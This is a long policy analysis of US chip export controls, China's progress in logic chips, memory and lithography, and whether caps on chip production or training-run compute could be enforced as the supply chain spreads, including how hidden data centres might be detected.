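Nobody has a good figure for how much computing capacity Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent worldwide. As an upper limit on Chinese rentals, that is much too high to be useful, because most of that capacity serves other customers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses rented capacity without some form of customer checks.

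A rule that BIS introduced on 19 November 2026 requires a licence from anyone who knows that restricted chips are going to a data centre, in any country, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that sellers must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership. If the data centre will not provide enough information, the seller must resolve the doubt before shipping. The rule also requires licences for most advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

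The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 30% utilisation, that many chips would perform about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. A customer just under the threshold could pass the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than two months but would not reach 10²⁵ within a year. The rule combines the capacity of linked data centres, but it was not written as a cap on training, and nobody has to report how much computation a customer's model used.

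BIS (2026) described the rule as written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this wording as a sign of disagreement inside the government. BIS also maintains that the 2023 rule always prohibited such rentals, which surprised companies that had relied on the agency's earlier advice.

### How policy and company interests changed

The rules for chips have changed often. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. The rule never took effect in practice. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it, and BIS formally withdrew most of it in November 2026. Washington also restricted the H20 chip in April 2025 and relented in July. By then, smugglers had moved more than $1 billion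 worth of AI chips into China in about three months, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Epoch AI.

In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. BIS followed in January 2026 with a rule that replaced near-automatic refusal with case-by-case review. Under the conditions listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), Nvidia's shipments to China could not exceed half of what it shipped to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and buyers had to screen their own customers. Chips that entered the United States on their way to China also faced a 25% tariff.

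Few chips reached China under the new rule. By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, according to licensing records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. If each chip cost about as much as an H100 did in 2025, that was around 80,000 chips, or about a tenth of the number approved. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments but gave no reason.

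The Chinese government was the main obstacle to imports of US-approved H200 chips. It wants its companies to use domestic chips and withheld approval for large imports, so about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong had nearly as much computing power as all the chips that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled into China over two years. China stopped about as many chips at its border as the United States, acting without its help, had failed to keep out. An agreement that both governments wanted to enforce might therefore let through far fewer chips than the export controls have, although Beijing was protecting its own chip industry, not trying to limit compute.

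Nvidia's position has shifted with its circumstances. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months to sell the H200 to China, arguing that keeping American chipmakers out would help their Chinese rivals. The company also opposed the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority in buying AI chips. Its opposition succeeded with the White House's support, and Senator Jim Banks, the bill's sponsor, says Nvidia spent $5 million fighting it. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, Huang said the most advanced chips should go to American companies first. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Banks then accused him of now favouring the bill he had fought.

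The political climate had turned against Nvidia by then. On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist.

Three bills gained support from the scandal. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include them in the annual defence act, which Congress had not yet passed:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, and restrict remote access to them. Eastland reports a ban of at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues described the revised bill as permanent.
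- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- The Match Act would further restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. American officials would first negotiate with allied governments and then apply US controls to foreign companies.

The administration had helped draft parts of these bills without endorsing them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Match Act matters most to ASML, which expects China to provide about 20% of its 2026 revenue. An earlier version would have barred ASML's staff from maintaining restricted machines in China. The later version allows this with American permission, which toolmakers will count as a small victory. The bill also shows how far Washington may go when allied governments and companies want to keep selling, because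 it would bind a Dutch company through American law if the Dutch government did not agree.

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) defends the more relaxed policy. It argues that strict controls make sense only if a few years' delay would let the United States reach superintelligence first. Otherwise, they shut American companies out of a very large market and leave it to Huawei. The argument depends on a February 2026 judgement that AI progress had levelled off, which later models have made hard to defend. Brookings also cites GLM-5, a Chinese model whose developer trained it entirely on domestic chips. CNAS found that a year earlier, only two of 22 notable models developed in China had used Chinese chips.

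### What this means for stock limits and run caps

Smuggling does less damage to a production cap than to export controls, because a smuggled H100 is still a chip that TSMC made and Nvidia sold, so regulators would have counted it at the factory. If they capped world output at 4 million chips and smugglers took 300,000 of them to China, the world would still have only 4 million new chips. The processors that reached Huawei also came from TSMC's production lines.

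A ceiling on how many chips each party holds would fare much worse. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 chips is more than three times the 202,000 that a world census with a 1% error would miss. In 2025 CNAS was still recommending that BIS require companies to report when restricted chips are transferred outside the United States. Regulators could track initial sales through a few large companies but often had little information about resales.

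The export controls also provide no evidence about whether chipmakers would accept lower output. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November 2026 rules could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion the following year. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, replied that they would not affect total revenue because so many other customers were waiting, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia loses little revenue by giving up Chinese customers while demand exceeds supply. A production cap would eliminate sales that Nvidia could not make up with other buyers, and the company fought much milder measures in 2025.

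Small leaks of chips can undermine a cap on the size of training runs more easily than a limit on a country's total supply. CNAS describes one reported order of 2,400 H100s for a Chinese customer, worth $120 million. At 30% utilisation, those chips could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, more than the caps proposed by Scher and colleagues and by Al Ramiah and colleagues. The controls have held China's total computing power far below America's, but CSIS argues that the total matters less than how many chips one developer can gather. It judged that China already had enough chips to match training runs on 100,000 chips, but might not keep up once a single run needed millions. Limiting a country's supply therefore reduces the number of large runs its developers can carry out, and may eventually limit the size of the largest, but it does not keep any particular run below a fixed size.

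Frequent policy changes are a problem for both instruments. In less than two years, Washington issued and abandoned a worldwide licensing system, banned and unbanned the H20, and allowed sales of the H200. The ban on EUV sales stayed in place throughout, perhaps because Washington and The Hague both kept supporting it and because it covers a few very large machines from one seller.

### Whether better enforcement would have stopped the leaks

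CNAS argues that smuggling grew partly because the government spent so little on stopping it. BIS's enforcement budget fell in real terms even after the agency took on the chip controls and new sanctions on Russia. In three reported cases, smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit, compared with an annual enforcement budget of $55 million. The whole agency had $191 million in 2025, which Nvidia's data-centre business now takes in every four hours at the rate reported in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026). The White House had asked Congress for $313 million for 2026, and CNAS expected fines to cover most of the increase.

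The history of chip tracking supports this reading. An industry group that includes Nvidia called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But Nvidia had privately told the sponsor of the Chip Security Act that it could be done, according to an *MIT Technology Review* report summarised by Newsroom America. Shortly before Huang's Senate hearing, the company announced that it would require smaller cloud customers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can locate processors for government audits. If Nvidia could do this in late 2026 under political pressure, it could perhaps have done something similar earlier, which might have made some of the missing chips easier to trace.

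More money would have helped less inside China, where American agents cannot inspect a data centre or prosecute a dealer. CNAS did not estimate how much smuggling a larger budget would prevent, and Epoch AI's estimates of detection rates are so uncertain that any improvement would be hard to measure. Government policy, rather than weak enforcement, allowed some of the leaks. BIS agents had little basis for stopping Chinese companies from renting chips in Malaysia while their own agency advised that selling computing capacity was not an export. The Commerce Department also approved the 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers.

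## How long is the concentration likely to last?

TSMC, Samsung and other leading firms are building plants in new countries, most extensively in the United States. The new plants give more governments authority over production but leave the same companies in charge. China is the only country trying to build a complete AI chip supply chain without those companies. If it succeeded, persuading a handful of firms would no longer be enough to restrict supply.

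### New plants for the same firms

TSMC announced its Arizona plant in May 2020 and took nearly five years to start volume production there. The plant opened with a 4 nm process, about two years after TSMC's factories in Taiwan began making 3 nm chips. In April 2025 TSMC said that about 30% of its capacity at 2 nm and below would eventually be in Arizona. If TSMC kept 90% of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips, about 27% of that world capacity would be under direct American authority, with no change in the company's market share.

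Samsung is building an advanced fab in Taylor, Texas, where it agreed in 2025 to make chips for Tesla. Intel began production on its newest process in Arizona the same year, mostly for its own processors. Rapidus, which Japanese firms founded in 2022 with government support, made its first 2 nm test transistors in 2025 and aims for volume production in 2027. It is a new chipmaker, but its process comes from IBM and its EUV machines from ASML. In 2024, the Biden administration aimed for the United States to make about a fifth of the world's leading-edge logic chips by 2030.

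Europe has made less progress. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, recounts that the EU set out in 2023 to raise its share of world chip production from about 10% to 20% by 2030. Germany offered Intel more than €10 billion for an advanced fab, but the project fell through. France and Italy backed a joint plant in Crolles that makes chips on intermediate processes. The European Court of Auditors reported in 2025 that the European Commission itself forecast a share of only 11.7% for 2030.

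Packaging and memory are moving more slowly than logic. When Nvidia and TSMC showed the first wafer of Blackwell chips from Arizona in October 2025, the wafer still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC and the packaging company Amkor both plan plants in Arizona, and SK Hynix plans to package HBM in Indiana from about 2028. The largest new investments in memory are still in South Korea. According to The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*, Samsung ordered about 20 EUV machines for one new fab in Pyeongtaek, more than a quarter of the roughly 70 that ASML makes in a year. SK Hynix committed 11.9 trillion won, about $8 billion, to EUV machines for two Korean sites.

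The Elcano Royal Institute argues that chipmaking tends towards control by one or two large players because it requires a lot of capital. It also describes the relocation of chipmaking as a project of one bloc. Under Pax Silica, a declaration that the United States and its partners signed in December 2025, countries such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands would develop the supply chain together, while others could buy the products on terms set in Washington. The declaration is not binding, but if investment follows it, more countries will host advanced plants while still depending on the present leaders.

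### What SMIC and Huawei can make

China's advanced logic chips come almost entirely from SMIC, the country's only foundry with a 7 nm-class process. SMIC is short of capacity. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that it ran its fabs at 93.7% utilisation in the second quarter of 2026 and told customers to expect higher prices. Most of SMIC's output is older types of chip, so its total sales are a poor guide to its AI production.

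Estimates of its advanced capacity vary widely. SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put capacity for 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (May 2026) describes a plan to increase 7 nm and 5 nm output fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month. That implies a starting point of about 20,000, less than half of SemiAnalysis's end-2025 figure.

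Even the lower figure is 240,000 wafers a year, compared with about 400,000 that the four large American designers used in 2025. SemiAnalysis calls its estimate conservative and calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Huawei's AI processors a year if it made nothing else. That is an upper bound, because SMIC also makes phone processors. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, treat fab capacity as a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than design skill.

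A Chinese wafer also produces less computing power than a Taiwanese one. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC gets substantially fewer good processors from each wafer than TSMC on equivalent processes. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports from a teardown of a Huawei phone chip that SMIC was fitting in more transistors, but that the chip still used power less efficiently than foreign rivals.

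Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. The best of them was Huawei's Ascend 910C, which performed 60% as well as an H100 in a DeepSeek test cited in the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. If all 1.65 million had matched it, they would have equalled 990,000 H100s, about 5% of all the AI computing power sold by the end of that year. The true share must be lower, since many were weaker.

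Huawei aimed to make about 750,000 of its newer Ascend 950PR chips in 2026 and expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to about $12 billion. Tom's Hardware reports that the revenue forecast is based on orders already received from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Huawei has also brought forward its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, to early 2027 and plans further generations in 2028 and 2029, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. If each generation doubles the computing power of the last, as Huawei promises, its chips will be eight times as powerful in 2029 as in 2026. Nvidia is improving its chips in the same ways and can also use TSMC's denser processes.

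Epoch AI expects this to leave Huawei's chips about three to four years behind Nvidia's through 2030. It estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled memory. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

### The memory bottleneck

No Chinese company could make HBM in volume by November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. The United States has barred Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron from selling HBM to China since December 2024. Huawei says it designs its own HBM but does not name the manufacturer.

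The most likely domestic supplier is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which already has 9.5% of world revenue from ordinary memory chips. It has sent samples of HBM3E, a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory, to several Chinese chip designers and planned limited production by the end of 2026. Only 20–30% of its stacks work, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, and in tests they performed more like the previous generation. These details come largely from anonymous reports, but they fit Epoch AI's view that memory will limit Huawei for the next two years or so.

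A lack of money is unlikely to hold CXMT back. It earned about $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and is building an HBM packaging plant in Shanghai that will cost at least $2.5 billion. Yields usually improve with practice, so the present gap is a poor guide to 2030. Epoch AI expects the shortage to ease as Chinese production grows towards the end of the decade. But that growth can take years. Another Chinese chipmaker, XMC, began building an HBM line in Wuhan in February 2024, and nobody had confirmed any production from it by late 2026.

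### Home-made lithography machines

SMIC and CXMT have no EUV machines, so they make their advanced chips with immersion DUV machines, mostly from ASML. Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, has begun making a domestic version. It planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (The Straits Times, with reporting by Reuters and The Information). *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts ASML's output at about 130 a year, so Aishengna's 2027 target is only about 15% of that.

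The machines needed further testing, and a Reuters source described them as far from matching ASML's. Analysts at JP Morgan warned that a handful of machines proves little about whether a fab could run them reliably over thousands of wafers. The machines may be most valuable as insurance, because Chinese fabs would need an alternative if Western governments stopped ASML's sales to China or the maintenance that goes with them. China still accounted for 16% of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026.

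Chinese firms have made more progress in other kinds of equipment, such as tools for etching and depositing material. James reports that they now outsell KLA in both, but this comparison makes them look stronger than they are because KLA mainly sells inspection tools.

EUV is much harder. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team of former ASML engineers had finished a prototype in Shenzhen in early 2025, using parts from older ASML machines and from Japanese companies. The prototype generated EUV light but had not made a working chip. Two people who knew the project said its worst weakness was the optics, because the team could not get mirrors like those Zeiss makes for ASML. James's August 2026 account still describes a prototype that has not made chips.

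The Chinese government's target for working chips from its EUV prototype was 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. A working chip from a prototype is only an early step toward commercial production. ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips made with EUV followed in 2019. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work at ASML, thinks a Chinese machine is certainly feasible, and notes that China has the advantage of knowing that commercial EUV works.

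Langdao Silex, a Shanghai startup, unveiled a prototype EUV light source in October 2026 that it said used 90% Chinese components. Its output was 15 watts, while ASML's commercial machines use sources of several hundred watts. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts mass production three to five years away. That estimate covers only the light source, which would then have to work with mirrors, masks and the rest of a machine.

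Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks China is unlikely to have an EUV machine suitable for mass production within the next decade. He told The Korea Herald that Nikon and Canon, which once dominated lithography, never managed to build one. He also suspects that China publicises its prototypes partly to persuade Washington that restrictions are pointless (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). South Korea's chipmakers compete with China's, which may influence local opinion, but Ahn's arguments are about engineering.

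Even after building a working EUV machine, a Chinese manufacturer would still have to produce many more. If it built five in its first year and 20 in its second, as Aishengna plans to do with DUV machines, two years of production would equip roughly one fab the size of Samsung's in Pyeongtaek.

### Clouds and national computing projects

Cloud provision is already spreading among more companies, and the five hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's new sales has fallen well below their share of existing AI computing power. Their share of the total will fall much more slowly. If companies sell another 20.2 million H100-equivalents and the hyperscalers take 60% of them, including chips they design themselves, the hyperscalers would own 26.4 million of 40.4 million, or 65%, compared with 71% at the end of 2025.

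Governments are also adding buyers. Nvidia already supplies sovereign AI projects, and the European Commission has proposed up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. But most of these projects change only who owns the chips. A French or Emirati data centre full of Nvidia processors adds an owner, and perhaps a government, for inspectors to deal with, while still depending on Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers.

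China is the main exception. Its government has pushed data centres to use domestic chips, and DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei processors at a site in Inner Mongolia. Huawei wants to connect as many as 100,000 processors in a single cluster to make up for the weakness of each chip. It has also explored selling in Malaysia and Egypt, but it cannot meet demand at home, so exports will probably stay small for now. If exports grew, other countries could build national clouds that American rules on Nvidia would not affect.

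### Where each stage may stand by 2030

The table gives a judgement based on this evidence. "Independent" means without the firms that now dominate the stage, although Chinese fabs will still use many ASML machines they bought earlier.

| Stage | Will the leading firms spread to more countries? | Will China have an independent supply? |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Unlikely, since ASML has little reason to move assembly | First working chips are possible, but mass production is unlikely |
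| Advanced logic | Yes, mainly to the United States and Japan | Yes for 7 nm-class chips, but probably not for the newest processes |
| Advanced packaging | Partly, with plants planned in Arizona | Probably, since Huawei already ships finished AI chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | Partly, while most production stays in South Korea | Probably, with lower yields or an older generation |
| AI chip design | Several American firms already compete with Nvidia | Already, but about three to four years behind Nvidia |
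| Ownership and cloud services | Already under way | Already, within China |

The judgement about memory is the least certain and affects the others most. If CXMT's memory yields rose quickly, many more of SMIC's wafers could become finished AI chips without any progress on EUV.

### Forecasts and their foundations

Forecasts seem to disagree about when the concentration will end, partly because they describe different milestones. Bernstein Research is among the most optimistic about China. According to the news site Forkast, Bernstein projects that domestic firms will supply 55% of China's AI chips by 2027, up from 17% in 2023, and that their capacity will exceed Chinese demand by 2028.

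| Source | Forecast | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Replicating the supply chain would probably take over a decade, even for advanced countries | The decades of innovation and investment behind the present chain |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Dispersal is unlikely in the coming years | The size and complexity of frontier fabs |
| Epoch AI | Huawei's output stays near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 on Chinese memory alone | Estimates of memory supply and chip performance |
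| Ahn, in The Korea Herald | Mass production with Chinese EUV machines is unlikely within a decade | ASML's long development and its rivals' failures |
| Reuters | First working chips from a Chinese EUV machine in 2028 or, more realistically, 2030 | Anonymous people close to the project |
| Bernstein, in Forkast | China's AI chip capacity exceeds its demand by 2028 | A projection of Chinese supply and demand |

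The estimate of over a decade comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose writers call their proposals first drafts that nobody should treat as authoritative. The 18 years ASML took to get from a prototype to commercial chips support the estimate, as does the record of Nikon and Canon. The main objection is that China can copy ASML by hiring its retired engineers and taking apart its old machines, while ASML had no such predecessor to copy in 2001.

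It also matters when the decade starts. Reuters describes the Shenzhen prototype as the result of a six-year government programme, so the work began around 2019. A programme that needed 12 years would finish in 2031, five years from now. The insiders' date of 2030 for a first working chip is compatible with this. It is also compatible with Ahn's scepticism, because he is predicting when factories could use such machines at scale.

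The disagreement between Epoch AI and Bernstein is harder to resolve. Epoch AI's figure covers Huawei alone, which Forkast expects to have about half the Chinese market, so all Chinese designers together might produce twice as much. Even that would be a few per cent of Nvidia's output, which could satisfy Chinese demand only if demand were very small. But Chinese internet companies are already ordering more chips than Huawei can make. Bernstein must therefore expect far more usable memory than Epoch AI does, or be counting processors that SMIC could make but nobody could finish. Forkast's summary does not make clear which. Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, described an industry view that shortages would last until at least mid-2028, which is hard to reconcile with a Chinese surplus that year.

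A country also does not have to replicate the whole chain to evade a limit. SMIC makes AI processors without EUV, and the developer of GLM-5 has already trained a large model on Chinese chips alone. If Nvidia sold 10 million H100-equivalents in a year, 1% of them (100,000) running at 30% utilisation could almost reach the loosest cap on a training run in the debate within a year. The claim that concentration will last a decade is therefore fairly strong for the best chips in the largest quantities, but much weaker for the smaller quantity that a strict limit would have to control.

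### Does using a chokepoint wear it out?

In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman used the term "weaponized interdependence" for the way governments exploit the hubs of global networks. A state with legal authority over a hub, such as a payments system, can watch what passes through it or cut its opponents off. People often infer that such coercion undermines itself, because its targets, and other countries that fear being next, start to build alternatives to the hub. If so, limits on AI compute would weaken the supply chain concentration they depend on.

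Events in China since the export controls fit this argument. Chinese buyers who would probably have preferred Nvidia have turned to Huawei, which gives Huawei and SMIC the revenue and experience to improve. According to Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek prepared its V4 model with Huawei's engineers and did not give Nvidia or AMD the same early access. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research told Kwang and Lee that Beijing can keep funding chipmakers without worrying about returns, which makes the chipmakers partly immune to the sanctions.

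The usual reply is that China wanted self-sufficiency long before October 2022. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, a state-backed company, set out to build lithography machines in 2002. In 2015, the Made in China 2025 plan named semiconductors as a priority. In 2019, China began a drive to recruit foreign-based chip experts, with signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000. XMC started its HBM line ten months before the United States banned HBM exports.

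Some of these dates are weaker evidence than they look. The United States began pressing the Netherlands to stop EUV sales to China in 2018 and put Huawei on its trade blacklist in 2019, so the recruitment drive may have been a response to that earlier pressure. XMC may have expected the HBM ban, since the chip controls were already in force. Only the first two examples clearly came before any attempt to use the chokepoint, and neither had produced an advanced lithography machine by the time the restrictions began. China already had the ambition, but the controls probably made the effort more urgent and brought it more customers.

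The controls also cut off equipment and parts that China needed. Three people familiar with the EUV project told Reuters that restrictions had slowed China's progress for years and constrained Huawei's production of advanced chips. Shah agrees that they slowed China's most advanced chipmaking in the short term. Nobody can observe how Chinese chipmaking would have developed without the controls, so their net effect is a matter of judgement. Most plausibly, they sped up the shift in Chinese demand towards domestic chips but slowed the industry's progress towards meeting that demand.

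Relaxing the controls has not reversed that shift. When Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, Beijing held back most of the imports. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites industry observers who say the move to domestic chips is now irreversible whether the United States tightens or loosens its rules. State media have an interest in saying so, but Beijing's treatment of the H200 supports the claim. The Elcano Royal Institute also doubts that selling Nvidia chips to China will keep Chinese developers dependent on them, because those developers have shown that they can move to a different type of chip within months.

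The evidence comes from China, which has a large market, a large engineering workforce and a government willing to spend heavily. Few other countries could respond in the same way. But export controls mainly restrict China and a few other countries, while a worldwide production cap would limit supplies to everyone, including the governments that now host the dominant firms. Japan has already funded a new chipmaker, Rapidus, without facing any such restriction. If China agreed to a cap, it would lose its most obvious motive for building an alternative to the present supply chain, but it would still want its own in case the agreement failed.

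## Which limit would survive better if fabrication and cloud provision spread?

If chipmaking and cloud provision both spread, a loose cap on training runs, at around 10²⁷ FLOP, would probably outlast a cap on chip production. Such runs normally need large buildings, which inspectors can look for regardless of who made the chips. If only cloud provision spread, a production cap would hold up better, because the same few factories would still make the chips. A strict run cap of 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP would be the most fragile, since enforcers would have to know where almost every chip was. Better algorithms would weaken all these limits over time by reducing the computation developers need. Much also depends on whether the countries that start making chips join the agreement.

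### Three tasks and where each breaks down

Koopmanschap and Barten give the most systematic account of where enforcement would fail. Their principle is that wherever anyone has enough computing power to break an agreement, that computing power must be under a control regime, meaning arrangements that would detect a violation and stop it. They divide the work into three sub-problems:

- Preventing escape from the control regime: making sure that nobody uses chips in monitored facilities for prohibited work.
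- Preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition: making sure that every new chip goes to a monitored facility.
- Detecting hidden capacity: finding chips that already exist outside monitored facilities.

For each sub-problem, they ask how small a violation can become before the policies against it stop working. They call this size the enforcement breaking point and express it in training compute or an equivalent measure, such as a number of chips.

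They find no clear point at which monitoring facilities would stop working. Inspectors know where each chip is and can have it switched off as a last resort. A lower threshold makes monitoring more expensive, because more organisations could break the rules, but monitoring still works.

New chips are also fairly easy to control, whatever the threshold, as long as there are few enough fabs to monitor or close. The weakness is that someone could build a secret fab, which becomes more practical as developers need fewer or simpler chips.

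Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden data centres to fail first. They think enforcers could find most sites of at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents (about 10 megawatts) if nobody is trying to hide them, but smaller sites would be much harder to detect. A secret fab would be larger and easier to find than the data centre that used its chips, so control over new chips would last longer than the search for data centres. They also find that the eight proposals they compared contain many more measures for monitored facilities than for new chips or hidden sites.

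This analysis covers only technical feasibility, and Koopmanschap and Barten warn that legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes may stop enforcement before technical limits do. The figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single study, which shows that people can find sites of this size but not that smaller ones are undetectable. Intelligence agencies may find smaller sites than public researchers can. Koopmanschap and Barten also do not work out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or how governments should respond to a violation.

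Their most important assumption for this question is that the supply chain will stay concentrated, which they expect for the coming years. If it did not, enforcers could no longer halt world production by closing a handful of plants. Hidden sites could also keep receiving new chips, so enforcers would have to keep searching for them for as long as the agreement lasted. And if a government stayed out of the agreement and built its fabs openly, enforcers would know where the chips came from but have no control over them. In that case, control over new chips could fail before detection does, at any threshold.

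### Finding hidden data centres

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents has to remove about 10 megawatts of heat, usually through cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. The building may cover only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. A row of towers beside a small building therefore looks unusual from above.

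The four sites the satellite study missed drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Its sample included no other sites below 10 megawatts, so the study provides no evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts.

Public researchers already study data centers close to the 10-megawatt line. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites by 4 August 2026. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* describes a site with about 20,000 H100-equivalents and 16 megawatts of computing equipment, where satellite images showed 17 cooling units on the roof of an unfinished building. But the operator was not hiding the site, and Epoch AI could also use permits and company statements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that such documents are not enough on their own, because images showed gaps between company announcements and activity on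 the ground.

Images also do not reveal who is using a building. Epoch AI, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, said that even a perfect analysis of a data centre might leave this unknown, and that the many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of AI computing power.

A government that wanted to hide a site could generate its own electricity, so that nothing appeared in a utility's records. Scher and Thiergart point out that the US Navy alone has at least 100 reactors, each producing tens of megawatts of electricity or more. The government could also refuse to let foreign aircraft fly over its territory. The heavy data traffic of a training run stays inside the building, so outsiders who monitor the internet would see little of it. Sensors that pick up vibration from pumps and fans have to be close to the site, so they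 can help confirm a suspicion but not find a site. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore leave open that a determined state could hide even a site above the 10-megawatt line.

The 10-megawatt line will also become less useful as chips become more efficient, because satellites reveal power use and cooling, while a cap limits computation. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one Google site held 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts in September 2026, or about 840 per megawatt. It projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts for the third quarter of 2028, or about 2,290 per megawatt. Computation per megawatt would therefore grow about 1.65 times a year, close to the 1.6 that Scher and Thiergart cite for chips in general.

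The 107,000 H100-equivalents that could exceed 10²⁷ FLOP in a year at 30% utilisation would draw about 127 megawatts on the 2026 figures and 47 megawatts on the 2028 figures. If efficiency kept improving at the same rate, they would fit within 10 megawatts by about the end of 2031. Satellites could then miss a single site large enough to exceed even the loosest cap in the debate.

### Five ways the supply chain could spread

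The table gives a judgement on each case, assuming that hidden sites are about as hard to find as they are today.

| What spreads | Are the new producers inside the agreement? | What fails first for a production cap | What fails first for a run cap | Which holds up better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants of the present firms | Probably, since most hosts are US allies | A host government's willingness to enforce it | Little changes | Both, about as well as now |
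| One independent Chinese chain | Only if China signs | Cross-checks between companies' records | Confidence that no hidden chips exist | A loose run cap |
| Many independent chains | Probably only some | Agreement on quotas, then the count | Any strict cap | A loose run cap |
| Clouds only | There are no new chipmakers | Very little | Checks on customers | A production cap |
| Chipmaking and clouds | Probably only some | Control over total output | Strict caps and checks on customers | A loose run cap, with difficulty |

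When TSMC builds in Arizona or Samsung builds in Texas, the same company keeps the records and inspectors have a few more plants to visit. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 fabs needed for AI chip production. The main new risk is that a host government could order its local plants to ignore a cap. With about a quarter of the world's most advanced logic capacity in Arizona, Washington could realistically do this. But the plants would still need Dutch machines and, for now, mostly South Korean memory, so other governments could respond. Relocation makes little difference to a run cap, which depends on data centres and developers.

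An independent Chinese chain would weaken a production cap more than a run cap. Inspectors can compare TSMC's processor figures with the memory makers' figures because the companies are separate and in different countries. SMIC, Huawei and CXMT all operate under the Chinese government, which could make their figures agree. If China signed the agreement, inspectors would therefore have to rely more on what they saw inside the plants, though there would still be few plants to visit. A run cap would also require foreign inspectors in China, but satellites would give them some independent evidence about the largest data centres.

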